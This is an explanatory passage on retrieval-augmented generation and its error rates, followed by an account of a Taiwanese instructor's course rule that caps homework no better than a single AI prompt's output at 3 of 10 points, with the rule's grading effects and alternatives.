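In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Sun divides the standard RAG process into loading the documents, cutting them into passages, indexing the passages, finding the relevant ones, adding them to the prompt and generating the answer. A common way to find relevant passages is to turn the question and each passage into embeddings, then pick the passages whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the question's. Another is to look for shared keywords, which works better for terms such as product codes. In effect, RAG automates part of Tsai's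 advice by adding relevant facts that the user left out of the question.

It is most useful for information that is recent, rare or private. A lecture from National Taiwan University (2024) shows a model completing "Taiwan's current president is" with "Tsai Ing-wen", who had left office that May, because the model had learned from older text. Retraining it for every change would be expensive, but adding a new document to a collection takes seconds.

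RAG can fail when the search misses the right passage or returns an outdated one, and the model can also misread a good passage or add claims that are not in it. Both steps have to work, so if the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 95% of the time, about 86% of answers will be properly supported. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but they still erred far too often for a lawyer to skip checking. The tests date from 2024, and today's tools may be more accurate.

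### Responsible use and the homework rule

Tsai's outlines cover ethics only in general terms. One of the four course goals is to explore the social and ethical challenges of generative AI and propose solutions, and the description stresses 「負責任地使用 AI」 (using AI responsibly). The sixth session covers both ethics and the uses of language models. Tsai does not name any particular risk in the outlines, so Tsai's views on copyright, jobs or the dangers of more powerful AI are not clear from them.

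Tsai is much more specific about homework. National Chengchi University's autumn 2025 outline encourages students to work with language models, but work no better than what a single prompt could produce earns at most 3 points out of 10. A separate clause treats submitting a single prompt's direct output as plagiarism. The two rules are compatible because the cap depends on the work's quality, while the plagiarism clause depends on its source. Read literally, the cap also applies to work written entirely by the student if it is no better than what one prompt could produce.

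Homework and reflections make up 75% of the grade, so low scores on them can fail a student. A student who scored 3 out of 10 on every assignment would get 22.5 of those 75 points. Even with full marks for the project and class participation, the total would be 47.5, and undergraduates in Taiwan normally need 60 to pass. Extra credit is available, but the student would need at least 12.5 points of it.

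There is a good case for such a rule. A ban would make little sense in a course on generative AI and would be hard to enforce, while unrestricted use could leave students with good marks and little understanding. Bastani and colleagues found evidence of this danger in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. Tsai's rule gives students a reason to keep working after the first answer, though it doesn't provide such hints.

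One problem is that the level that earns 3 points rises with every new model. In 2023, language models could already write the course's handwritten-digit program from one prompt. Agents can now plan a task, write the code, test it and fix the errors after a single request. Students who can pay for a better model may reach the 3-point level more easily. It is also unclear what should count as a single prompt, since it could be one sentence or three pages of specifications that took an afternoon to write.

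To apply the cap properly, a marker would have to try the assignment on a current model, probably several times because the results vary. This work falls to teaching assistants with 25 or 30 students each, and the partner universities can set their own grading rules, so the standard may differ between schools. Tsai has nevertheless kept the general approach. According to the autumn 2026 course information published by the National University of Tainan, students are still encouraged to work with language models but may not hand in the result of one prompt as homework.

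National Taiwan University's February 2026 guidance for teachers suggests another approach, in which students state which tool they used, what they asked it, how much of the work it did and what they changed. They remain responsible for any mistakes. This record would show Tsai's assistants how a student got from the first answer to the final version, which the finished homework cannot. But it depends on students being honest, and a language model can invent a convincing record. Answers to a few questions in person about why the program works would be harder to fake, but questioning thousands of students would take a lot of time.
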